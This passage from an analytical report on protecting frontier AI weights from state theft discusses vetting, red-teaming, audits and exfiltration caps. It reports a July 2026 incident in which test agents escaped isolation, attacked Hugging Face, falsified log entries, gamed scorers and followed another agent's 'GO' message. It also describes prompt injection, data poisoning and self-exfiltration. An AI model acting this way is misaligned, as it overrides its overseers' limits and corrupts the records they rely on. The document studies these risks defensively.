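Even a government investigation covers a person's life only up to a certain date, so it cannot find payments that begin afterwards. Later checks can, but privacy and employment laws limit how far an employer can examine someone's bank accounts, family, health or private messages, and the limits vary by country. A laboratory with offices in several countries may therefore have to apply different checks to people who do the same job. Thiergart and colleagues count the legal work this requires among the investments a company must make before it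 can run the highest tier.

Deep vetting also creates sensitive files that the company must protect. To judge whether someone is open to pressure, the company has to record debts, affairs, illnesses and relatives abroad. An intelligence service that stole these files would know whom to threaten, and the 2015 theft of the US government's clearance files shows that the risk is real. A company should keep only what it needs for its decision, and store it away from the systems most employees can reach.

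### Foreign staff and the risk of discrimination

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on foreign hiring like those in the aerospace and defence industries. AI laboratories recruit all over the world, so they would lose many of their researchers under strict limits. Many innocent people would also come under suspicion because of where they were born.

A state may find it easier to pressure someone whose parents live under its control, so foreign ties are relevant to vetting, but nationality is a crude measure of them. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's staff come from a rival state and are each three times as likely as other staff to spy for it. They would account for a quarter of the expected spies. If the company excluded all of them, it would lose a tenth of its staff and still have three-quarters of the risk. The state would then presumably try harder to bribe the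 remaining staff.

The law also restricts such rules. After Alfozan's arrest, his lawyer, William Pernik, complained that his client's birthplace had attracted the most attention. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything", he said in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), adding that national origin is a protected status. As a defence lawyer, Pernik has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that rejected applicants for their birthplace alone could face a serious legal challenge. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, also forbids government vetters to discriminate unlawfully.

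Asking everyone the same questions about specific risks is fairer and probably more effective. A company can require all custodians to declare outside income, foreign business interests and relatives whom a government could threaten. Ding would have broken such a rule by not declaring the monthly payments he allegedly received, whatever his nationality. Spies will lie, but a company that discovers an undeclared payment has a reason to act before it has proved a theft.

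Discrimination can also weaken the defence against recruitment. An employee who expects suspicion because of her passport has a reason to keep quiet when a foreign official contacts her. In the example of the five custodians, the state's chance of success fell to 10 per cent because half of those who refused reported the approach. If only one in ten of them had reported it, the chance would have been 22 per cent.

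## What if the model helps the thief?

Laboratories increasingly let AI models write code, run experiments and search logs, often with the permissions of the employee who set the task. A model in that position could do much of what a recruited employee would do. It could help a thief in three ways:

- as a hacking tool for attackers outside the laboratory
- as an insider that attackers steer, by planting instructions in what it reads or by corrupting its training data
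- on its own, by copying its weights out of the laboratory (self-exfiltration) or by letting an outsider in.

There is good evidence that models can hack and some evidence that outsiders could steer them, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a model stealing a lab's weights.

### A hacking tool for outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack this network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed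 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, chance could explain Mythos Preview's rise from three to six. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because the April version had never completed it.

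The networks had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the attacks started from inside the network. AISI therefore says that its results do not show how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems. The results are even weaker evidence of how well they would work against a laboratory at SL4.

Attackers have already used a model this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the attacks as tests of defences, and used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented some results, so people had to check its work.

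A hacking model can work continuously on many targets at once, though it doesn't give a state access to a company, as a human accomplice does for one company. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated company attack cost about £65. At that price, £1 million would pay for about 15,000 attempts. However, the same assessment found the models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, so thousands of attempts on one laboratory might mainly warn its defenders.

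Cheap zero-days would help a state more than cheap labour. Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A state could use its zero-days more freely if a model could soon find replacements. Suppose this cuts the added cost of stealing weights worth $10 billion from $50 million to $5 million. The state would then break even with a 0.05 per cent chance of success, down from 0.5 per cent. If the model also raises the state's chance of getting through each of eight independent layers of defence from 50 to 60 per cent, its chance of getting through all eight rises from about 0.4 to 1.7 per cent.

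A laboratory can use its newest model to find and fix flaws before outsiders can use that model. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on how capable openly published models are. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a 32-step network test. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. A state can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider can control its use.

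### Planted instructions and poisoned data

A model that works inside a laboratory already has access that an outside attacker lacks. It also reads web pages, research papers and other people's code. An attacker can write some of that text and include a planted instruction, which is meant to make the model do something its user did not ask for. An attacker can also add poisoned data to the model's training set. These are examples that teach the model to behave differently when it sees a particular cue, called a trigger, and normally the rest of the time.

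For a spy agency, planting an instruction for the model has a large advantage over recruiting a person, because a model that ignores the instruction may never mention it, while a person who refuses a bribe may report it.

One text can also affect every copy of the model that reads it. If two human approvers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 per cent. Suppose instead that the approvers are two copies of the same model reading the same poisoned document, which has a 1 per cent chance of working on that model. The chance that both approve may then be close to 1 per cent, so the second approval may add almost no protection.

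The evidence for this threat is mostly indirect. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to act maliciously in secret, and later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers controlled the training, and an outside attacker would not. Woodward and Rogoyski report that attackers are already poisoning public code repositories, and that AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) can spread the malicious code to other projects. Some of that code may end up in the training data of new models.

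The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how easily a message can steer an agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. No outsider wrote the message, but an attacker who could post there could have tried the same thing.

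### Why screening is unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues require laboratories to screen incoming data for harmful text in an isolated staging area, but *Open Questions*, a page of their SL5 draft, calls detection "an active research problem".

A planted instruction is hard to spot because it can look harmless. "Include the configuration file with your results" is a normal request from a colleague but an attack when it comes from a stranger's web page. Poisoned training data is even harder to spot, because each example can look innocent and the harm may appear only after training. Even then, testing the model will reveal the harmful behaviour only if someone happens to use the input that triggers it.

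Even a good filter is inadequate for this amount of text. Suppose a laboratory screens 10 million documents, ten of them poisoned, with a filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. Staff would have to read about 10,000 clean documents, and there would still be a 10 per cent chance that at least one poisoned document gets through. An attacker who can practise against a similar filter will do better. If they reduce the detection rate to 50 per cent, at least one poisoned document will almost certainly get through. A filter's score on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against a state. Thiergart and colleagues also list how to test and certify these filters as an open question.

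Isolation is therefore more valuable than filtering. A laboratory should assume that any model that has read outside text may be following someone else's instructions, and limit what that model can reach. For example, a model with no access to the enclave could read research papers and pass on only tables of measurements in a fixed format. This would not work for initial training, which needs large amounts of ordinary text.

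### What the agents did in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the agents that misbehaved were stuck on tasks from that group of 198.

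Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

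Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program for their test worked. Early accounts said that the agents were looking for the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce correct ones. The agents expected the program to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

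According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The table compares what they did with what self-exfiltration would require.

| Step | What the agents did | What they did not demonstrate |
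|---|---|---|
| Leave the test environment | Reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it | Escape from anything like a weight enclave |
| Reach the weights | Gained administrator access to OpenAI research computers | Reading protected weights |
| Move them out | Downloaded private files, including one of 731 megabytes | Moving a terabyte, about 1,400 times as much |
| Find somewhere to run | Took over a rented environment belonging to another company's customer | Getting enough accelerators for a frontier model |
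| Avoid being stopped | Stayed active from 8 to 19 July | Hiding from people who were looking for them |

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an earlier run of the same test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. The alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, 11 days after agents had regained internet access. In the earlier example of a 1-megabit outbound cap, a thief needs about nine days to take a one-terabyte model compressed tenfold. If detection were that slow, the thief would have time to finish.

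### Ability without a known wish to steal

The July agents had several of the abilities a weight thief needs, but there is no evidence that they tried to steal weights. OpenAI's summary mentions no such attempt. The outside investigators could not settle what the agents might do in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the July agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They mostly tried to fool the automatic scorer.

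Woodward and Rogoyski argue that talk of models "going rogue" distracts from OpenAI's failure to contain them. They are right that better isolation would have prevented the attack, whatever caused the agents' behaviour. But a model could steal weights even if theft was not its goal. The agents attacked another company because its data seemed useful for an unrelated task. A future agent might copy weights for a similar reason, perhaps because a second copy running elsewhere would help it finish its task. An attacker could also plant an instruction telling the agent to steal them.

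Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reports in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that models have shown early forms of self-exfiltration and self-replication in research settings. It adds that models won't necessarily act the same way in ordinary use as in these artificial tests. OpenAI's follow-up experiments support this caution. Its models' tendency to break into systems during the hacking test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is OpenAI's own preliminary result, and a laboratory can't assume that every research project will use the same safeguards as ChatGPT.

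A model acting on its own would leave investigators with no recruiter, payment or secret meeting to find. But if the model copied itself to a poorly guarded rented server, a state that had played no part in the copying could steal it from there without attacking the laboratory.

### Which defences still work

The SL5 Task Force classes a model as an insider if it tries to copy itself out, but version 0.1 of its draft includes no measures designed specifically for this threat. *Threat Model* says this is because defences against states largely cover it too, and the Task Force expects to address it more directly in later versions. That reasoning is fair for measures built into hardware, but weaker for measures that rely on honest staff, because the model may be doing the staff's work.

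| Measure | Why it works against a model | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound cap | The limit is the same whoever sends the data | The model writes the device's software or can change its settings |
| Signed code | The enclave rejects programs that someone has altered since approval | The model writes a harmful program and another copy approves it |
| Dual authorisation | The model still needs two people's approval | The approvers are copies of the model, or people who rely on its summary |
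| Logs | Unusual activity leaves a record | The model can alter the record or is the only one that reads it |

The outbound cap is the strongest of these, and it also gives people time to react. After the July incident, OpenAI told responders to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. A one-terabyte model could be sent out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. A cap of 1 megabit per second would let out only about 0.02 per cent of it in 30 minutes.

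Signing code protects against harmful changes only if the review before it catches them. Suppose a model writes 10,000 changes a week and engineers have time to read 200 closely. If they choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of reading any particular harmful change. The laboratory can use another model to review the rest, preferably one from a different developer with different training data, so that the same poisoned text is less likely to affect both. It should also keep the programs that enforce the cap, sign code and record approvals small enough for people to read in full.

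Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent records from July, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. The ones they noticed were all small, obvious tests, but they may have missed better-disguised ones. OpenAI says that the tampering it observed never affected the logs its own monitors use. But the records it gave the investigators did contain false entries, so it matters which logs a company relies on. It is safer to have separate equipment record the traffic leaving an enclave than to keep the record on a machine the model can control.

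### Vetting a model like an employee

Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by acting in ways that could cause harm, and suggest that the definition can also cover AI systems. A model may have a hidden behaviour from its training, or change because of something it reads while working, just as a spy may join a company with hostile intentions or turn against it later. Employees tend to collect permissions as they move between jobs, and a model could collect them by telling a manager that it cannot finish its task without wider access.

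Apollo Research wants the US government to extend its insider-risk programmes to the AI models it uses. Agencies would test each model in conditions like those in which it will be used, monitor it continuously and decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke its access. A laboratory could adopt the same rules. However, Apollo overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff.

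A company vets people by examining their past, debts and relationships. A model has none of these, but the company can give it the same test thousands of times. If the model does nothing harmful in 3,000 independent trials, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such tasks. That rate would be reassuring in an employee who handles a few sensitive requests a month. But if copies of the model carry out 100,000 such tasks a day, the same rate could mean up to about 100 harmful actions a day. The result also holds only if the model behaves at work as it does in tests. A company has grounds to doubt that it will, because the July agents reasoned at length about how they would be scored.

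Punishment deters some people from spying, but Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether an AI system can be meaningfully held accountable. Models have little ability to act on physical objects, which helps the defender. A model cannot carry a portable drive out of the building, so it must either send the weights through a connection that the laboratory controls or get a person to carry them.

Human conspirators risk exposure whenever they approach a colleague. Martin and Mercer wrote in October 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, but the July incident has made that view outdated. Agents with different tasks found each other, divided the work and sometimes risked failing their own task to help the group. A few refused to take part. One of these noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face and called this "clearly unethical", but the break-in continued.

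A company can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, which it cannot do with an employee's thoughts. The July agents often described their plans openly and showed little sign of trying to hide this reasoning, unlike their action records. OpenAI was not monitoring this reasoning during the test, but it says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Martin and Mercer also warn that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, and future models may reveal less.

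Withdrawing a model's access is harder than dismissing an employee, because a model can run in many places at once. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locking away the weights. They later found another version from the same family still in use, and shut it down on 29 July. A laboratory cannot rely on revoking its models' access unless it has an accurate list of every copy and version.

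## How can anyone tell whether a defence would hold against a state?

Ordinary criminals attack a laboratory all the time, so it can measure how well it resists them. If its staff receive 10,000 fraudulent emails a year and three lead to a stolen password, the security team knows roughly how well its filters and training work. It has no such record for top-priority state operations (OC5). Even the most capable states run only a handful of these across all their targets, and a successful one may stay secret for years. The laboratory cannot easily stage a realistic one either, because its testers lack a state's zero-days, tapped cables and recruited suppliers.

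Companies therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as specialists' opinions, audits, staged attacks, drills and mathematical proofs. Most of these are better at exposing a weak defence than at confirming a strong one.

### Scores from 32 specialists

Where nobody can count attacks, the simplest substitute is to ask people who know how attackers work. RAND did this in 2024 for its 38 methods of attack. It interviewed 32 specialists:

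- six government officials who specialise in information security
- six people from the security industry
- 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security
- four independent AI specialists
- two specialists on insider threats.

They estimated how feasible each method was, commented on a draft of the combined scores, and discussed them in workshops.

The scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each is an estimate of the chance that a single operation of a given class could carry out a given method. It depends on whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. The target is assumed to have only SL1 defences, plus any defence that the method is meant to overcome. For example, if the method is breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, the target is assumed to have such hardware.

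Each score reflects fewer opinions than the number of interviews suggests, because most specialists commented on only a minority of the methods. If each had commented on ten of the 38 methods, a typical score would reflect about eight opinions, only one or two of them from government officials. Some specialists gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average.

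The specialists disagreed about OC4 and OC5. Their scores also varied widely for physical break-ins, tampered supplies and human spies, though they mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. RAND notes that opinions varied most on methods that academics rarely study or that few attackers use. Secrecy probably widens the disagreement, since an official who has seen such an operation may not be free to describe it to the others.

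A wrong score can put a defence at the wrong security level. RAND generally assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. If the specialists gave OC4 a score of 1 for a method that states secretly use in routine operations, the defence against it might appear only at SL5. A company that had built everything on the SL4 list would still be exposed to that method. RAND warns that its scores may well be too low, because states probably have methods unknown to the specialists.

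Some of these disagreements call for calculation and measurement rather than more opinions. RAND's specialists argued heatedly over whether limits on outgoing data are extremely useful or ineffective. A company can settle part of that argument by calculating how long a theft through a given link would take and then measuring the link.

### Passing an audit

An auditor compares a company's defences with a list of required controls by reading documents, questioning staff and examining systems. A thorough audit can establish that the company has the controls and uses them. Audits are useful because many break-ins exploit a forgotten account or an incorrect setting.

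RAND suggests using its benchmarks to identify companies that fall short. For example, a company that lets one person acting alone copy the weights is clearly not at SL3. An audit cannot show that the benchmarks are sufficient, because a company that has everything on the SL5 list could still lose its weights to a method of attack that nobody anticipated.

Organisations with strict security requirements have often failed to keep states out. RAND cites an American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate critical infrastructure in the United States, and concludes that the security requirements for those industries do not reliably protect them. It also lists organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, among them several American intelligence agencies.

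Audit results can also mislead when auditors report them as a total. If a company meets 95 of 100 requirements, an attacker needs only one of the five gaps. Sampling can also miss a single gap. If a researcher has left an extra copy of the weights on one of 5,000 servers, an auditor who checks 50 of them at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A program that searches every server is much better than an auditor for this task.

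Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside auditors had examined its early ASL-3 design and made important suggestions for improving it. The company also held several general certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but it was still working to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An exception may be harmless, but a company with 100 good controls and an unknown number of exceptions cannot know how well it is protected. None of these audits could show that Anthropic would withstand a targeted state attack, which was outside the scope of ASL-3.

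An audit is worth less if the company carries it out itself. The draft SL5 Standard allows companies to audit their own secure buildings, but lists this among its *Open Questions*. A site manager who approves a building knows it better than any outsider, but also has to answer for delays. If an inspection finds an unshielded pipe that would take three months to fix while billions of dollars' worth of accelerators sit idle, the manager has a strong reason to call the fault minor. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by bringing in an outside inspector who reports to its board.

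### What RAND asks of a red team

A red team is a group that a company hires to attack it. Unlike an auditor, a red team can find a gap between two controls that each work as intended. RAND's requirements for these tests increase with each level.

| Level | Staged attacks | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | None required | The security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation tests the system before the company considers it secure | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws; fake phishing emails to staff |
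| SL3 | Continuous testing, including of buildings; an elite outside red team | Frequent searches for intruders; decoys |
| SL4 | Continuous research into attacks on the weight interface; a red team with a proven record of dealing with foreign intelligence services | Attempts to get data out of the protected setup |
| SL5 | All of the above | A search for zero-days in crucial systems; formal verification of key hardware |

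From SL3 upwards, the red team should include people as skilled as those at Project Zero, a Google group that looks for zero-days. RAND wants the company to give them substantial funding, its designs and source code, and an employee's login details. The company should also grant any further access they request that would let them test another part of the system.

The red team's inside access partly makes up for the tools it lacks. On its first day, the team can study network plans that a state might spend a year working out. To imitate a state with a zero-day that defeats the login system, the company can give the team a working login and see how far it gets. RAND also wants the team to test each independent layer of defence separately. If one layer fails, the company should treat the whole system's security as having failed, even if the other layers would have stopped the attack.

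A red team cannot imitate some of a state's methods because they are crimes, such as threatening an engineer's parents, bribing a chip designer at another company or corrupting a factory. RAND suggests a limited substitute, in which the security team stages suspicious approaches to employees and checks whether they report them. The company learns how often employees report such approaches, which matters because a state's recruiters fear being reported. But it learns little about what employees would do if someone offered them $50 million or threatened their families.

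A state can also put far more work into an attack. A red team of ten people working for three months does 2.5 person-years of work, while an OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for three years does 3,000, or 1,200 times as much. AI models that find software flaws can help the red team do more in its three months, but a state can use them too.

### Twenty failed attacks

Suppose that a red team makes 20 independent attempts to steal the weights and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 20 failures in a row is

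(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>

If a company's defence survives all 20 independent test attacks, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate of such attacks is below about 14 per cent. A defence that fails 14 per cent of the time, or about one time in seven, would still survive all 20 tests about one time in 20.

Much lower rates are also dangerous if the attacker keeps trying. With a 5 per cent chance per operation, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent operations is

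1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%

A company that has survived 20 attempts cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that each attempt has a chance of success as high as 14 per cent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the next 20 attempts succeeds is 95 per cent.

Ruling out lower success rates takes many more tests.

| Success rate the company wants to rule out, with 95% confidence | Failed attempts needed in a row |
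|---|---|
| 14% or more | 20 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.5% or more | 598 |

The last row matters because a state that spent an extra $50 million trying to steal weights worth $10 billion would break even at a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If each test had the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, 598 tests would cost about $6 billion. With the full OC5 budget, they would cost about $600 billion. At these prices, no company will prove its security against a state by repeating realistic attacks on the whole system.

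The figure of 14 per cent is an upper limit on the red team's success rate only, so a stronger attacker could succeed more often. For example, a red team without zero-days might have a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt, while a state might have a 40 per cent chance against the same site. The team would fail 20 times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and the company might conclude that it was fairly safe. The state would need only two attempts to have a better than even chance of getting the weights.

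The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. If the same ten people try 20 variations of the same three ideas, the company learns little more than it would from three attempts, and three failed attempts rule out only success rates above 63 per cent. It helps to hire several teams with different backgrounds and to forbid each new team to read the previous team's report until the new team has finished. A company that changes its software every week also has to repeat the tests, because the old results apply only to the old version.

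Testing each layer separately takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole site. If a site has four layers and each withstands 20 independent attempts, the success rate against each is probably below 14 per cent. An attacker who had to beat all four would then succeed less than about 0.04 per cent of the time. That takes 80 tests, whereas ruling out a success rate of 0.5 per cent by testing the whole site would take 598.

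The saving depends entirely on the layers being independent, which these 80 tests do not check. The company should therefore also assign one team to look for any person, supplier or component that could defeat two layers at once. The testers must be about as good as the state at attacking each layer, though this is easier to arrange when the company can give them the plans and initial access.

### Rehearsing the theft

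A company can avoid much of the need for zero-days by starting the test after the break-in. In an exfiltration drill, the testers already control a machine inside the protected setup and try to get data out. RAND recommends two versions for SL4. In the automated one, a program inside the setup continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In the manual one, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for less obvious routes out.

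Such a drill can check an outbound cap directly. The testers place a large file of random numbers in the weight enclave and try to move as much of it out as they can in a day. If the cap is 1 megabit per second, they should get out no more than 10.8 gigabytes. If they get out 20, either the cap is set wrongly or there is another way out. When an enclave has several outside connections, the testers need to use all of them at once, because each may stay within its own limit while the total exceeds the cap.

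The *Prevent Exfiltration* control in the SL5 draft requires periodic tests of this kind but lets the company decide how often to run them. A daily automated test seems reasonable, since it costs little and one careless network change can undo the isolation overnight.

Anthropic's accidental break-ins of 2026 show why such tests need to be frequent. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the company ran 141,006 tests of its models' hacking abilities in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. In a handful of tests, an error gave a model access, and it attacked outside organisations, treating them as part of the test. The breaches began as early as April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it checked its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

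An automated attempt to reach the internet at the start of each test would probably have revealed the error, but occasional checks might have missed it. If six of the 141,006 tests had internet access, a random sample of 1,000 tests would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including one of them.

A drill covers only the routes that the testers try. RAND cites experiments in which researchers sent data out of air-gapped computers through the internal speaker, or by making the memory modules act as Wi-Fi radios. A drill that tests only the network connection would miss both. These channels are usually slow, so they are a greater threat to encryption keys than to terabytes of weights.

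### Looking for intruders who are already inside

A state may have broken in before the testing began. In a compromise assessment, specialists search a company's machines for traces of an intruder, such as unfamiliar programs or connections to suspicious addresses. RAND recommends frequent assessments at SL3 and continuous ones at SL4 for every device with access to the weights. It also recommends comparing the software in use with a protected master copy to reveal any unauthorised change.

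Finding an intruder proves that the defences failed, but finding none is only weak evidence that they held, because a state can write new tools that leave unfamiliar traces. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is inside and the search would detect it three times in ten, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 15 per cent. Comparing machines with a master copy detects changes made after the copy was approved, but it misses malicious code that a supplier added before approval, because the master copy contains the same code.

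Decoys, often called honeypots, can catch intruders that these searches miss. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. No employee has permission to use the server, so an alarm when someone opens the file almost certainly means something is wrong. By contrast, most other monitoring produces many false alarms about honest staff.

RAND reports that many specialists consider decoys ineffective. How well a decoy works depends on what the intruder knows. An intruder who finds one real copy and nine convincing fakes, and picks one at random, has a 90 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. But an intruder who watches which files the accelerators load will know which copy is real, and so will a recruited engineer who works with it every day. RAND therefore advises keeping the decoys secret from most employees. Decoys are cheap enough to be worth having, but months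 without an alarm are not evidence that there is no intruder.

### Proof for the smallest parts

The methods described so far can all miss an attack that nobody thought of. A formal proof covers every possible input to a component, which ordinary testing cannot do even for small devices. A circuit with 64 bits of input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

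A simplified outbound cap shows how a proof works. The device may send *N* bits per second. It keeps a count *b* of the bits it may still send in the current second, and *s* is the number it has already sent. At the start of each second, *s* is 0 and *b* is *N*. Whenever the device sends a bit, it adds 1 to *s* and subtracts 1 from *b*. It sends nothing when *b* is 0. Therefore

*s* + *b* = *N* and *b* ≥ 0

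Both statements are true at the start of each second, and they remain true after each bit is sent. So *s* can never exceed *N*, no matter what data an intruder feeds into the device or in what order.

The proof depends on assumptions about the physical device. If an intruder can make its clock run ten times too fast, the device resets its count ten times a second instead of once and lets out ten times as much data. The proof is still correct, but only for seconds as measured by the device's clock. It also does not show that the factory built the circuit as designed, or that nobody has run a second cable around it. Inspectors have to check these things by other means.

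Proof is therefore most useful for the few simple devices on which everything else depends. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for formal verification of key hardware components, and the outbound cap is an obvious candidate. A company that proves the cap's design, inspects the finished device and regularly tries to send data past it has good evidence that data cannot leave through that link faster than the limit. That evidence is much stronger than any available for a claim about the whole company, such as that none of its custodians works for a foreign state.

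### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. According to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah, the newspaper attributed this to two people familiar with the matter. It also cited security assessments that warned of serious risks from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

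Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, and a RAND level is always someone's judgement, because RAND did not create a system for certifying companies. But the claim is plausible, because it fits Thiergart's impression in 2025 that most frontier laboratories were moving from SL2 to SL3, and because Hacktron AI's researchers reached some of OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026.

If the report is right, both companies may be able to stop many criminals, but neither has the defences that RAND considers necessary against even a state's standard operations (OC4). A company just below SL3 may not reliably stop even a single malicious employee. Both would be well short of SL4, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry once models can automate AI research.

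Anthropic was already trying to improve its security. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

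The number of flaws Anthropic fixed doesn't show how many remain. A company can estimate that by having two teams search the same systems independently. If one team finds 600 flaws, the other finds 500, and 300 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. It has probably found about half of all the flaws too, which puts the total at about 1,000. Together the teams have found 800 different flaws, so about 200 remain.

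This estimate will be too low if the teams search in similar ways, for example by using the same AI model. If 450 flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give only about 17 remaining flaws, even if there were hundreds that neither team's methods could detect. A state with different methods might find those flaws first.

Outsiders have little published evidence to check the companies' accounts against. Stelling and colleagues scored only written policies, and METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behave, not how well the company guards its weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 report mentions outside audits and simulated attacks but does not give their detailed findings.

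A company has good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but it could publish more without helping a thief. It could state who tested its defences, how long the testers worked, what access they started with, which kinds of attack they were forbidden to try, and whether they reached a dummy copy of the weights. Without these details, a claim to have passed a red-team test could mean a week of scanning the company's website or a year of attacks by former intelligence officers.

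Amodei has called for mandatory independent testing and audits, and for outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could repeat a company's exfiltration drills and choose for themselves which servers to search for forgotten copies. They would also become insiders whom a state might recruit, so they should be able to inspect the defences without being able to copy the weights.

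## What it costs, and what only a government can supply

Anthropic postponed a training run to improve its security. A company that wants SL5 will also have to pay for buildings, chips and staff, work more slowly and give up some products. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. This seems to be the only published cost estimate for SL5.

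| Cost | Published figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites | Nevo's estimate, without a breakdown |
| Chips | No price; less than 10 per cent lost performance for a secure weight module | A design target of Gekker and colleagues; nobody has built the module |
| Research speed | None; OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" in August 2026 | The company's description of its own containment measures |
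| Staff | About 100 people in the security team at SL4 | RAND's benchmark, which rests on expert judgement |
| Lost products | None | None |

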